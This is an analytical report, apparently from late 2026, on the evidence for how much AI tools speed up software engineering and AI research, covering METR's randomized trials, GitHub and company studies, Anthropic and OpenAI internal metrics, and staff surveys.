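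Developers might have been slower with AI because they did more on each task when extras were easier to add. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. However, developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the rest, whereas this explanation would have them slowed down more. Errors in the self-reported times don't seem to explain the slowdown either, because the length of the screen recordings gives almost the same result.

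The sample size is a more serious weakness. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced METR's result exactly from its public data, then applied a method better suited to so few developers. The interval for AI's effect on task time widened to between −0.2% and +42%, just including zero. The estimate also depends on how one averages. With AI, a typical task took 19% longer, but total hours rose by 24%. According to Lijo, a trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, the trial also can't show how often AI helped. The data are compatible with it having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

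The trial therefore doesn't quite establish that early-2025 tools slowed these developers down. It is much stronger evidence against the large speed-up that developers and experts had predicted.

### The follow-up of February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The trial's 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new projects were smaller and less mature. The design was the same, but METR now paid developers $50 an hour.

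The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect. The point estimates correspond to a speedup in coding on these tasks of about 1.22 times for the returning developers and 1.04 times for the new ones.

METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably sped these developers up, and that the true effect is probably larger than its estimates (METR, 2026). Its main reason is that developers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had done this.

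### How withheld tasks distort the result

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts each of the other four to one hour. All ten would take 40 hours without AI and 28 with it, or 30% less time.

To enter a task in the trial, a developer has to accept an even chance of doing it by hand. AI saves her no time on the first six tasks, but each of the other four would take her three hours longer by hand. So she enters the six and only one of the four. Those seven tasks take 28 hours by hand and 25 with AI, so the trial measures a saving of about 11%. Random assignment can't correct for the tasks she left out, because it only makes the comparison fair among those she entered. If she dislikes working by hand enough to refuse to take part, the trial misses her saving entirely.

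One participant told METR that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours on their own. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. As tools improve and the effect grows, such refusals become more common, so the trial loses more data on the tasks where AI helps most. The lower pay probably contributed too, so the refusals don't only reflect how useful AI is.

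Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks in that condition. This is worse than withholding tasks beforehand because it makes the two groups of tasks different. If people give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks in that group are shorter on average, and AI looks less helpful than it is.

Developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, but it is hard to say how much this matters, because the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the public data to check whether the expectations were at least partly right. Tasks on which developers expected AI to save an hour or more showed a 12% speed-up, compared with 5% for the others and 6% overall. TFD then calculated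 a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the relevant work was missing and that AI's effect on it was near the top of the range in the data. These assumptions were deliberately generous, but the calculation can't account for tasks unlike any that developers entered, such as one that AI shortens from 20 hours to two.

Working time has also become harder to define. A developer might have three tasks that would each take her two hours by hand, and run three agents at once to finish them all in three hours instead of six. If she records three hours for each task, AI will seem to have slowed her down. Some participants told METR that they had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

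METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Giving everyone the same task, as METR's pilot did with the fine-tuning script, also prevents developers from holding back tasks, but the task may not resemble their real work.

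### Studies that count output

Most other studies measure how much developers produce, and they do so in many ways. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants.

The largest randomized evidence comes from three field experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. According to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), developers completed 26% more tasks with an early AI assistant that suggested code as they typed, and the less experienced gained most. Becker and colleagues point out that task counts can rise without any real gain if people split their work into smaller pieces.

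In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would be using AI undetected. Developers who had adopted everything up to autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. This wasn't a randomized trial, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, although the researchers found no sign of that before adoption.

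They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing and releasing it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern in a study of 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

In June 2026 a US export-control directive cut off Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, creating a natural experiment on whether a better model helps developers. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. It estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points,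 with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

That measure had little room to improve, because about 93% of these users' pull requests were already being merged. In a sample, 95% of all pull requests were merged by their own authors. Hua also examined six ordinary model upgrades. Developers who switched to the new models then merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That makes a large immediate jump in merged pull requests unlikely, but developers may have used the better models for harder work.

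### From open-source work to AI laboratories

The trial closest to research work took place in the social sciences. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic reports giving Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. Over the next six months, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but didn't finish more papers ready to submit or post. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and the two groups used AI at similar rates: 42% of those with free access used it for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect of actually using an agent could therefore be considerably larger than 14%.

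Like METR's developers, research engineers at AI companies are experts working on large codebases they know well, and much of what they know isn't written down. But much of their code needn't be as tidy as a public project's, so they should lose less time cleaning up what an agent writes. They can also get new models early and run many agents at once. METR's 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to their work in late 2026, and the follow-up's speedups of 4% and 18% are probably too low.

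Undetected errors do more harm in research, however, and agents may make them harder to notice. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave 54 students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Students with the agent built a small website faster and more accurately, but they understood their own code much less well. The students were beginners compared with research engineers, and the agent ran on an old model. Still, the less an engineer understands her data pipeline, the less likely she is to notice that a count is slightly low.

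These trials all measure how much AI helps with coding or increases a person's output, not how much it speeds up AI progress overall. An AI company would also find it hard to run METR's design on its own staff. Anthropic's trial recruited people who weren't yet using agents, and few research engineers at a leading AI lab would now qualify.

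## Company records of AI-written code and AI-led research

AI companies can't easily run such trials on their own staff, but they publish records of how much of their code AI writes and what their agents work on. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that share in September 2026, a year after the forecast period ended, and only for its own code. The records also include more informative figures, such as how much research AI leads and how often people have to step in. The companies defined and measured all these figures themselves.

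### Amodei's 90% forecast

Amodei made the forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations. He added that within 12 months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code", according to Fortune (2025), although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. Taken literally, he was predicting that AI would write 90% of the world's new code by September 2025 at the latest, and nearly all of it by March 2026.

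The first deadline passed without this happening. That autumn, several articles reported that Amodei had said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* accepts this as a reasonable summary of what he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, but concludes that the claim probably wasn't true.

Some engineers had AI write all their code before their companies as a whole did. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote that he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon had also stopped writing code. The same month, Amodei predicted that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which involves much more than writing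 code. Even the longer deadline, January 2027, looks too early, since in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

Other companies count AI-written code differently. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30% of the code its engineers checked in involved accepted AI suggestions, which can include short completions offered while typing. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that OpenAI's models were writing or co-writing about as large a share of its code as Claude was at Anthropic. "Co-writing" could cover a program that a person mostly wrote.

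Claude Code made 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share for all AI tools must be higher, and nobody can count all the world's private code, but the 4.5% figure gives no reason to think that Amodei's forecast came true outside a few AI companies.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published the share of its code that Claude writes and the amount of code per engineer. The figures up to the second quarter of 2026 come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Later figures come from its share-offering filings, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 summarises in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

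| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits (%) | Claude's share of merged code |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Claude's share of lines merged to production |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | Claude's share of contributions to the codebase |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2024 level | Code the typical engineer merged per day |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Code contributed per engineer per day |

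Merging a change means adding it to the shared code. Anthropic calls its 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders had already estimated 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. If the September figure also includes these, part of the rise from 80% to 90% comes from the wider count. The wider count is arguably better for research engineering, since a lot of research code is scripts that a team runs a few times and throws away.

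The figures for code per engineer may not measure the same thing, so they may not show a trend. If they are comparable, output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising eightfold in about a year and a half. Better models, and engineers running many agents at once, could explain that. But the earlier figure is for merged code and the later one is for contributed code, which may include more. The earlier figure also describes the "typical" engineer. If that means the median, a few people running huge numbers of agents could have raised the later average without changing what most engineers did. (Anthropic's essay is imprecise about this, and elsewhere calls the eightfold figure an average and compares it with 2021 to 2025.) The difference in baseline matters less, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024.

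If Claude wrote 90% of the merged code, the amount it didn't write is also oddly large. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024. Forty-five times as much is 4,500 lines, which leaves 450 that Claude didn't write, or four and a half times the engineer's entire earlier output. Engineers probably don't type more than they did before. For the remainder to be no more than 100 lines, Claude's share would have to be about 98%, which "over 90%" allows. Otherwise, much of the remainder must be automatically generated code or lines that the records failed to credit to Claude. Either way, the percentage has become almost useless for tracking change, because if people keep writing 100 lines a day, a rise in Claude's share from 90% to 98% means that total output has grown fivefold.

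### Lines of code and hours of work

Suppose a job takes an engineer ten hours. She spends three writing 300 lines of code and seven planning the experiment, tracking down a fault and judging the result. With an agent, the program is 1,000 lines long, and the agent writes 900 of them. It writes longer code than she would have, and adds tests and charts she didn't ask for. She spends one hour instructing the agent, checking its code and writing the other 100 lines, and the rest of the job still takes seven. AI has written 90% of the code, and there is more than three times as much of it, but the job takes eight hours instead of ten, so the uplift to her labour is 1.25.

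Line counts can also understate an agent's work. When the engineer's model was learning too slowly, she spent all of Thursday finding the one line that needed fixing. An agent that found it would have saved her a day and added one line to its total. Anthropic describes a real case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken two to three days.

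So the share of lines can be wrong in either direction, but it probably greatly overstates productivity. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of code that has little value. Anthropic says that its own eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", though it adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines. In August 2026, midway through the quarter that the 45-fold figure covers, the company did not yet believe that AI was making its research twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). An eightfold rise in code implies a much smaller rise in research output if the other parts of research take as long as before.

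The volume of code has also multiplied outside Anthropic. GitHub received roughly one billion commits in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week. Demirer and colleagues found that developers using AI released only somewhat more software. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) points out that, in the same study, these developers wrote more than ten times as many lines of code. The post also mentions that the number of new papers has not surged, at least in economics.

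The value of the extra code is hard to measure. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they probably weren't worth four years of an engineer's time to the company, since it might otherwise have assigned someone to the job earlier. Agents do some work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and valuing that work at the cost of a person's time overstates the gain.

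More code also means more to review. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, much as Chen and Stratton found at other companies, so it has Claude read every proposed change before anyone merges it. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. By May 2026 many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was about as good as their own, having thought it worse in late 2025. If they are right, reviewers can perhaps read less closely, at least where a mistake would soon become obvious, which it might not in an experiment.

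### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports this estimate along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic will publish such figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

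Anthropic's own models rated how much of the work Claude had led, using a scale that distinguishes AI that "collaborates" with people from AI that "leads". Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes leading as making more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

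Because this is a share of work rather than of lines of code, an agent that finds a one-line bug can get proper credit. But the share depends on how one divides up the work. If a team finishes 100 jobs in a month and Claude leads the 26 shortest, Claude has led 26% of the jobs but perhaps only 5% of the work in hours.

The steep rise could also exaggerate how much Claude improved. Perhaps in February it needed slightly too much guidance on routine experiments for them to count as AI-led, and by August it no longer did. A modest improvement would then have made a large amount of work count as AI-led within a few months. That would still be a real change in how the company works, but it wouldn't mean Claude had become 26 times as capable of leading research, and there would be no reason to expect the share to keep growing at that rate.

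An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 gives some idea of what AI can do when it leads most of the research. A group of agents was asked how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's performance alone, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, though they worked for a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

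Claude may be too generous when it rates work by Claude. *When AI builds itself* partly checks for this in the earlier test of whether Claude proposes better next steps than researchers do. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real sessions in which the researcher was about to go in an unhelpful direction. A copy of Claude that could see how each session ended acted as judge. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion over the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This selection favored the models, because the researcher had chosen badly at every one of these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

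So the judge readily preferred a person's idea, which gives slightly more reason to trust the 26% figure, although rating who led a piece of work is a different task. The second set of moments also makes the original result much less impressive. Claude often improved on researchers' mistakes, but there is little evidence here that it chose next steps as well as they did overall.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

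In September 2026, OpenAI met a goal it had announced the previous autumn, to build an "automated research intern." Its definition of the intern refers to tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days but doesn't set a success rate, so a system could qualify and still fail at many of them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The announcement's most quoted figure is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, up from less than one before June. OpenAI measured how long its agents ran and converted the total into eight-hour days. A ratio of 3.1 therefore means about 25 hours of agent running time per human workday, which could be three agents during office hours or one agent around the clock. The ratio may sound like having three additional researchers, as *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*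 (Jungco, 2026) observes, but an hour of running time counts the same whether or not the agent makes progress.

Use was also uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. If running time is similarly uneven, a minority of the staff accounts for much of the 3.1. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects.

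The number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex and reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

A drop in requests for human help at OpenAI is humbler but more persuasive evidence. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel where people answer them. Agents seem to have replaced work that people had been doing, and nobody had an incentive to ask fewer questions just to improve a statistic.

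OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the list as covering more than 60 tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were writing more of it, and were also giving much more technical help and doing much more monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of their output.

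Counting output in tokens has the same flaw as counting lines of code, but in the opposite direction. A decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for a minor experiment runs to thousands of tokens, so planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if agents did all of it. But OpenAI states that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

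OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge whether its coding agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Longer tasks needed more steering, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Even in October, the agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks much shorter than the "few days" in the definition of the intern, so the label "intern" mostly describes the best that OpenAI's agents can do.

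These rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which probably removes a good deal of open-ended research. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they may keep the jobs they expect agents to fail at, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers hand over harder jobs, which lowers the rate, so it may understate how much the agents have improved.

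Anthropic's reported success rates are much higher than OpenAI's, but the difference is weak evidence of which company is closer to automating its research. On Anthropic's most open-ended tasks, 76% of Claude Code sessions succeeded without corrections in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, OpenAI grouped them by how long a person would need, and each used its own AI judge. The groupings aren't equivalent, because an open-ended question can take an hour to settle and a well-specified job can take a week.

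### The companies' interest in the numbers

Both companies gain from looking advanced. Anthropic put its code figures in documents for investors shortly before what could be the largest share offering ever, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Companies can be sued over false statements in such documents, so Anthropic is unlikely to have made the figures up. But it could choose which figures to include, and lines of code per engineer is one of the most flattering measures available. OpenAI reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay on how AI makes more work worth doing for businesses.

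Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research served a different purpose. The company published it days after Amodei had called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. A high number makes that call more urgent but may also attract regulators, so it is hard to say whether these motives would raise or lower the estimate on balance. However, both companies also published details that weaken their headline figures, such as the human interventions and the 20% result.

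People outside the companies can check a little of this from public code. Epoch AI studied the effort behind Codex by having three models from rival companies read more than 7,500 pull requests and estimate the hours of work in each, then taking the middle estimate. Long-winded code should inflate this measure less than it inflates a line count. But the models saw only one pull request at a time, and an estimate of effort doesn't show whether the change was worth making.

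Checking how research is going requires access to the companies. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR has already spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

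## Surveys and interviews about AI's effect on speed

AI companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff reported a 50% gain in productivity in August 2025 and a fourfold gain in April 2026, and informal estimates reached about twelvefold that autumn. Unlike a count of lines of code, these estimates can cover all of a person's work. But METR's 2025 trial showed that experienced programmers can believe AI is speeding them up while it slows them down. Anthropic also changed its questions and whom it surveyed, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with AI.

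### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

| Date | Who answered | Reported effect on their productivity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times on average |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 people, heavy users of Claude | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 people | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 people, in a poll on Slack | Geometric mean about 4 times |
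| Autumn 2026, internal models | Not published | About 12 times, informally |

In the best-documented survey, from August 2025, Anthropic (2025) asked staff how much they used Claude and how much more productive it made them. They said they used it in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and recalled that it had made them only 20% more productive then. Most of the gain came from producing more, as people spent only slightly less time on each kind of task. Some spent much longer, often because they had to debug code they hadn't written. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

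In response to METR's trial, Anthropic argued that its own staff might be better at choosing what to give to AI. Its staff said they avoided using Claude in much the same conditions that seemed to slow METR's developers down, such as large codebases and unwritten knowledge. Anthropic may be right, but METR's developers were also free to work without AI, and they misjudged when to do so.

The next two surveys were so small that one person's answer could shift the result. In the February 2026 survey, 16 people estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. If only one of them answered 700%, the mean without that answer is about 115%. That same month, Dario Amodei said on a podcast that coding models gave perhaps a 15% to 20% speed-up in total. Both estimates may be right, since he seems to have meant the company's overall pace, while his staff were judging their own productivity.

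For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked about productivity compared with having no AI at all, and reported the geometric mean of the answers. This method multiplies the n answers and takes the nth root, so answers of 2 and 8 give 4 instead of the ordinary average of 5, and a few huge answers matter less. Anthropic called the result "consistent with our own internal experience of the model".

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that outsiders could not tell what "productivity" meant in the claim of a fourfold gain. On a strict reading, Anthropic's AI is as valuable to it as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. On a looser reading, the typical employee would need four times as long to do this month's tasks without AI. Redwood Research guessed that the gain in the strict sense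 was about 1.55 times for all research labour and 1.75 times for research engineering.

The twelvefold figure is the least well documented. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, mentions it as something Anthropic staff say informally about internal models, and gives no sample or question. She takes it seriously because it is close to the tenfold uplift to research labour she derived from METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall progress, though she calls her own number very uncertain. Her tenfold uplift means the equivalent of each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, whereas the staff may have meant something much looser.

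### METR's criticism of the February survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used the February survey as its main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, because the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests. The survey asked the 16 staff members whether the model could do so within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

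METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey was little evidence for Anthropic's conclusion. One of its more serious objections was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the unanimous result would have sounded reassuring. Because of its own trial, METR also doubted that people can judge such things well, especially the best results anyone could get from a model that they themselves have barely used.

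The survey's framing may also have biased answers towards "unlikely". Staff could see from the title and opening that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level. The key question was in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted the five people who at first gave an answer other than "unlikely" to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no sign of strong pressure, but nobody asked the other eleven whether they had been too sceptical. According to METR, Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

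METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any key field of research. It recommended that the survey use a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also pointed out that ruling out full automation isn't enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and analysis while people only chose the direction.

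In Anthropic's surveys, staff probably overstate AI's usefulness when they estimate their own productivity, but the wording of the February question about replacing a researcher could make AI look weaker than it is.

### Speed and value

The two readings of Anthropic's fourfold figure differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose an engineer has one experiment to run this week, and it would take all 40 of her working hours without AI but takes 20 with it. She spends the other 20 on an interactive dashboard, polished charts and a small website for the project, which together would have taken her 360 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 400 hours without AI, so she has worked ten times as fast.

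But without AI she would have run the experiment and stopped there, not spent nine weeks on a dashboard, charts and a website. If her team thinks the extras are worth a fifth as much as the experiment, her week is only 1.2 times as valuable as it would have been without AI. Both numbers are correct, but the second is much closer to her uplift as a researcher and is the one that matters for whether AI research is going faster.

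This case is plausible. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, and their examples included dashboards. But some of the new work could be very valuable if AI lets someone run an experiment that was previously out of reach. A comparison of hours can then understate the gain.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

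Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work, and it published the results in May. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. To measure value, METR asked how many months people would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. "Valuable" meant whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

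The median answers on value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, while the median for speed was 3 times. METR had expected speed to be higher but was surprised that the gap wasn't bigger. It was also puzzled that the questions about months and fractions gave noticeably different results, since they should be equivalent. Someone who needs two months to match last month's work presumably produces half the value per month. The different results suggest that people find these questions hard to answer.

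METR had some reason to think the answers were too high. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, though they may have overcorrected or do different work. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed a gain in value of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident both were exaggerating.

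The sample in METR's survey isn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. Most didn't work at leading AI companies. METR would like those companies to survey their own staff with its questions, preferably managers, who may judge workers' output more realistically than the workers do.

### What a trend in biased answers can show

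A clock that is always ten minutes fast still measures correctly how long a meeting lasts. The same could be true of these surveys. If R is the uplift to labour that people report, U the true uplift and b the factor by which they exaggerate, then R = bU, and between two surveys

R₂ / R₁ = (b₂ / b₁) × (U₂ / U₁).

If people always exaggerate by the same factor, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the growth in their answers equals the true growth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it had actually made them about 0.84 times as fast, so b was about 1.5. If the same b applied to Anthropic's figures of 1.5, 4 and 12, the true uplifts would be about 1, 2.7 and 8, which is still an eightfold rise.

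There is little reason to expect b to stay the same at Anthropic, though. The company surveyed a broad sample, then heavy users, then a broad sample again, and it switched from ordinary averages to a geometric mean. It asked about new models around the time of their release, when people may be thinking of the tasks the model has just made easy and may not yet have noticed what now slows them down. As AI makes side projects easier, people will do more of them, and answers about speed will reflect the value of the work less closely. By autumn 2026, many staff had not worked without AI for a long time, so they were comparing their work with a way of working they could barely remember.

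METR's survey avoids some of this because the same people answered an identically worded question about three dates. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in the trial estimated at the time. But people who assume that AI keeps getting better will probably remember a rise whether or not they noticed one at the time. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their estimate for March 2027 matches the 2.5 they expected.

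One experiment provides a rough check on the recent part of the trend. In METR's fine-tuning pilot, people using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those using Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff had reported a median speedup of 2 times with Opus 4.6 and about 4 times with Mythos Preview, roughly a doubling. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are different models, and the pilot covered only one task, but its result makes it harder to attribute the whole rise in reported speedups to enthusiasm.

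Discounting the answers too heavily is also a mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected overall AI progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In its autumn assessment, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast at Anthropic.

### Interviews about abundant AI labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked what would happen to AI progress if labour stopped being scarce, which none of these surveys asks. In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies with the same skills, each working 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times as much labour, but computing power would keep growing at its usual rate. Each researcher estimated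 how long a real past project that had lasted at least a month would take in this scenario, and then did the same for AI progress as a whole.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Overall AI progress | Speed-up of experiments if none had bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2, 30 years' in 10 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 1.5 to 2 times |
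| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 2 to 5 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in about 4 months, 10 years' in 3 or 4 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1, 10 years' in 1 or 2 | 1.05 times |

Forethought sums this up as 2 to 20 times faster progress from 900 times the labour. Most of the researchers attributed the gap to the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more people thinking up experiments wouldn't help much.

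They disagreed about how far abundant labour could get around this. Small experiments would gain the most, because most of their time goes into writing code. But some methods only work in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, works for GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-2. Fixing bugs would save little on the largest runs, since teams have usually found the bugs in smaller runs first. But one researcher counted badly conceived questions as bugs and thought that avoiding them would save a lot. Some thought good researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as possible, while another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest and that better judgement would find more of them.

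Five people from Forethought's professional networks can't represent the field, and Forethought thinks they speak mainly for researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also leaves out the limits of human attention, which matter now. The copies in Forethought's imaginary company could check each other. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

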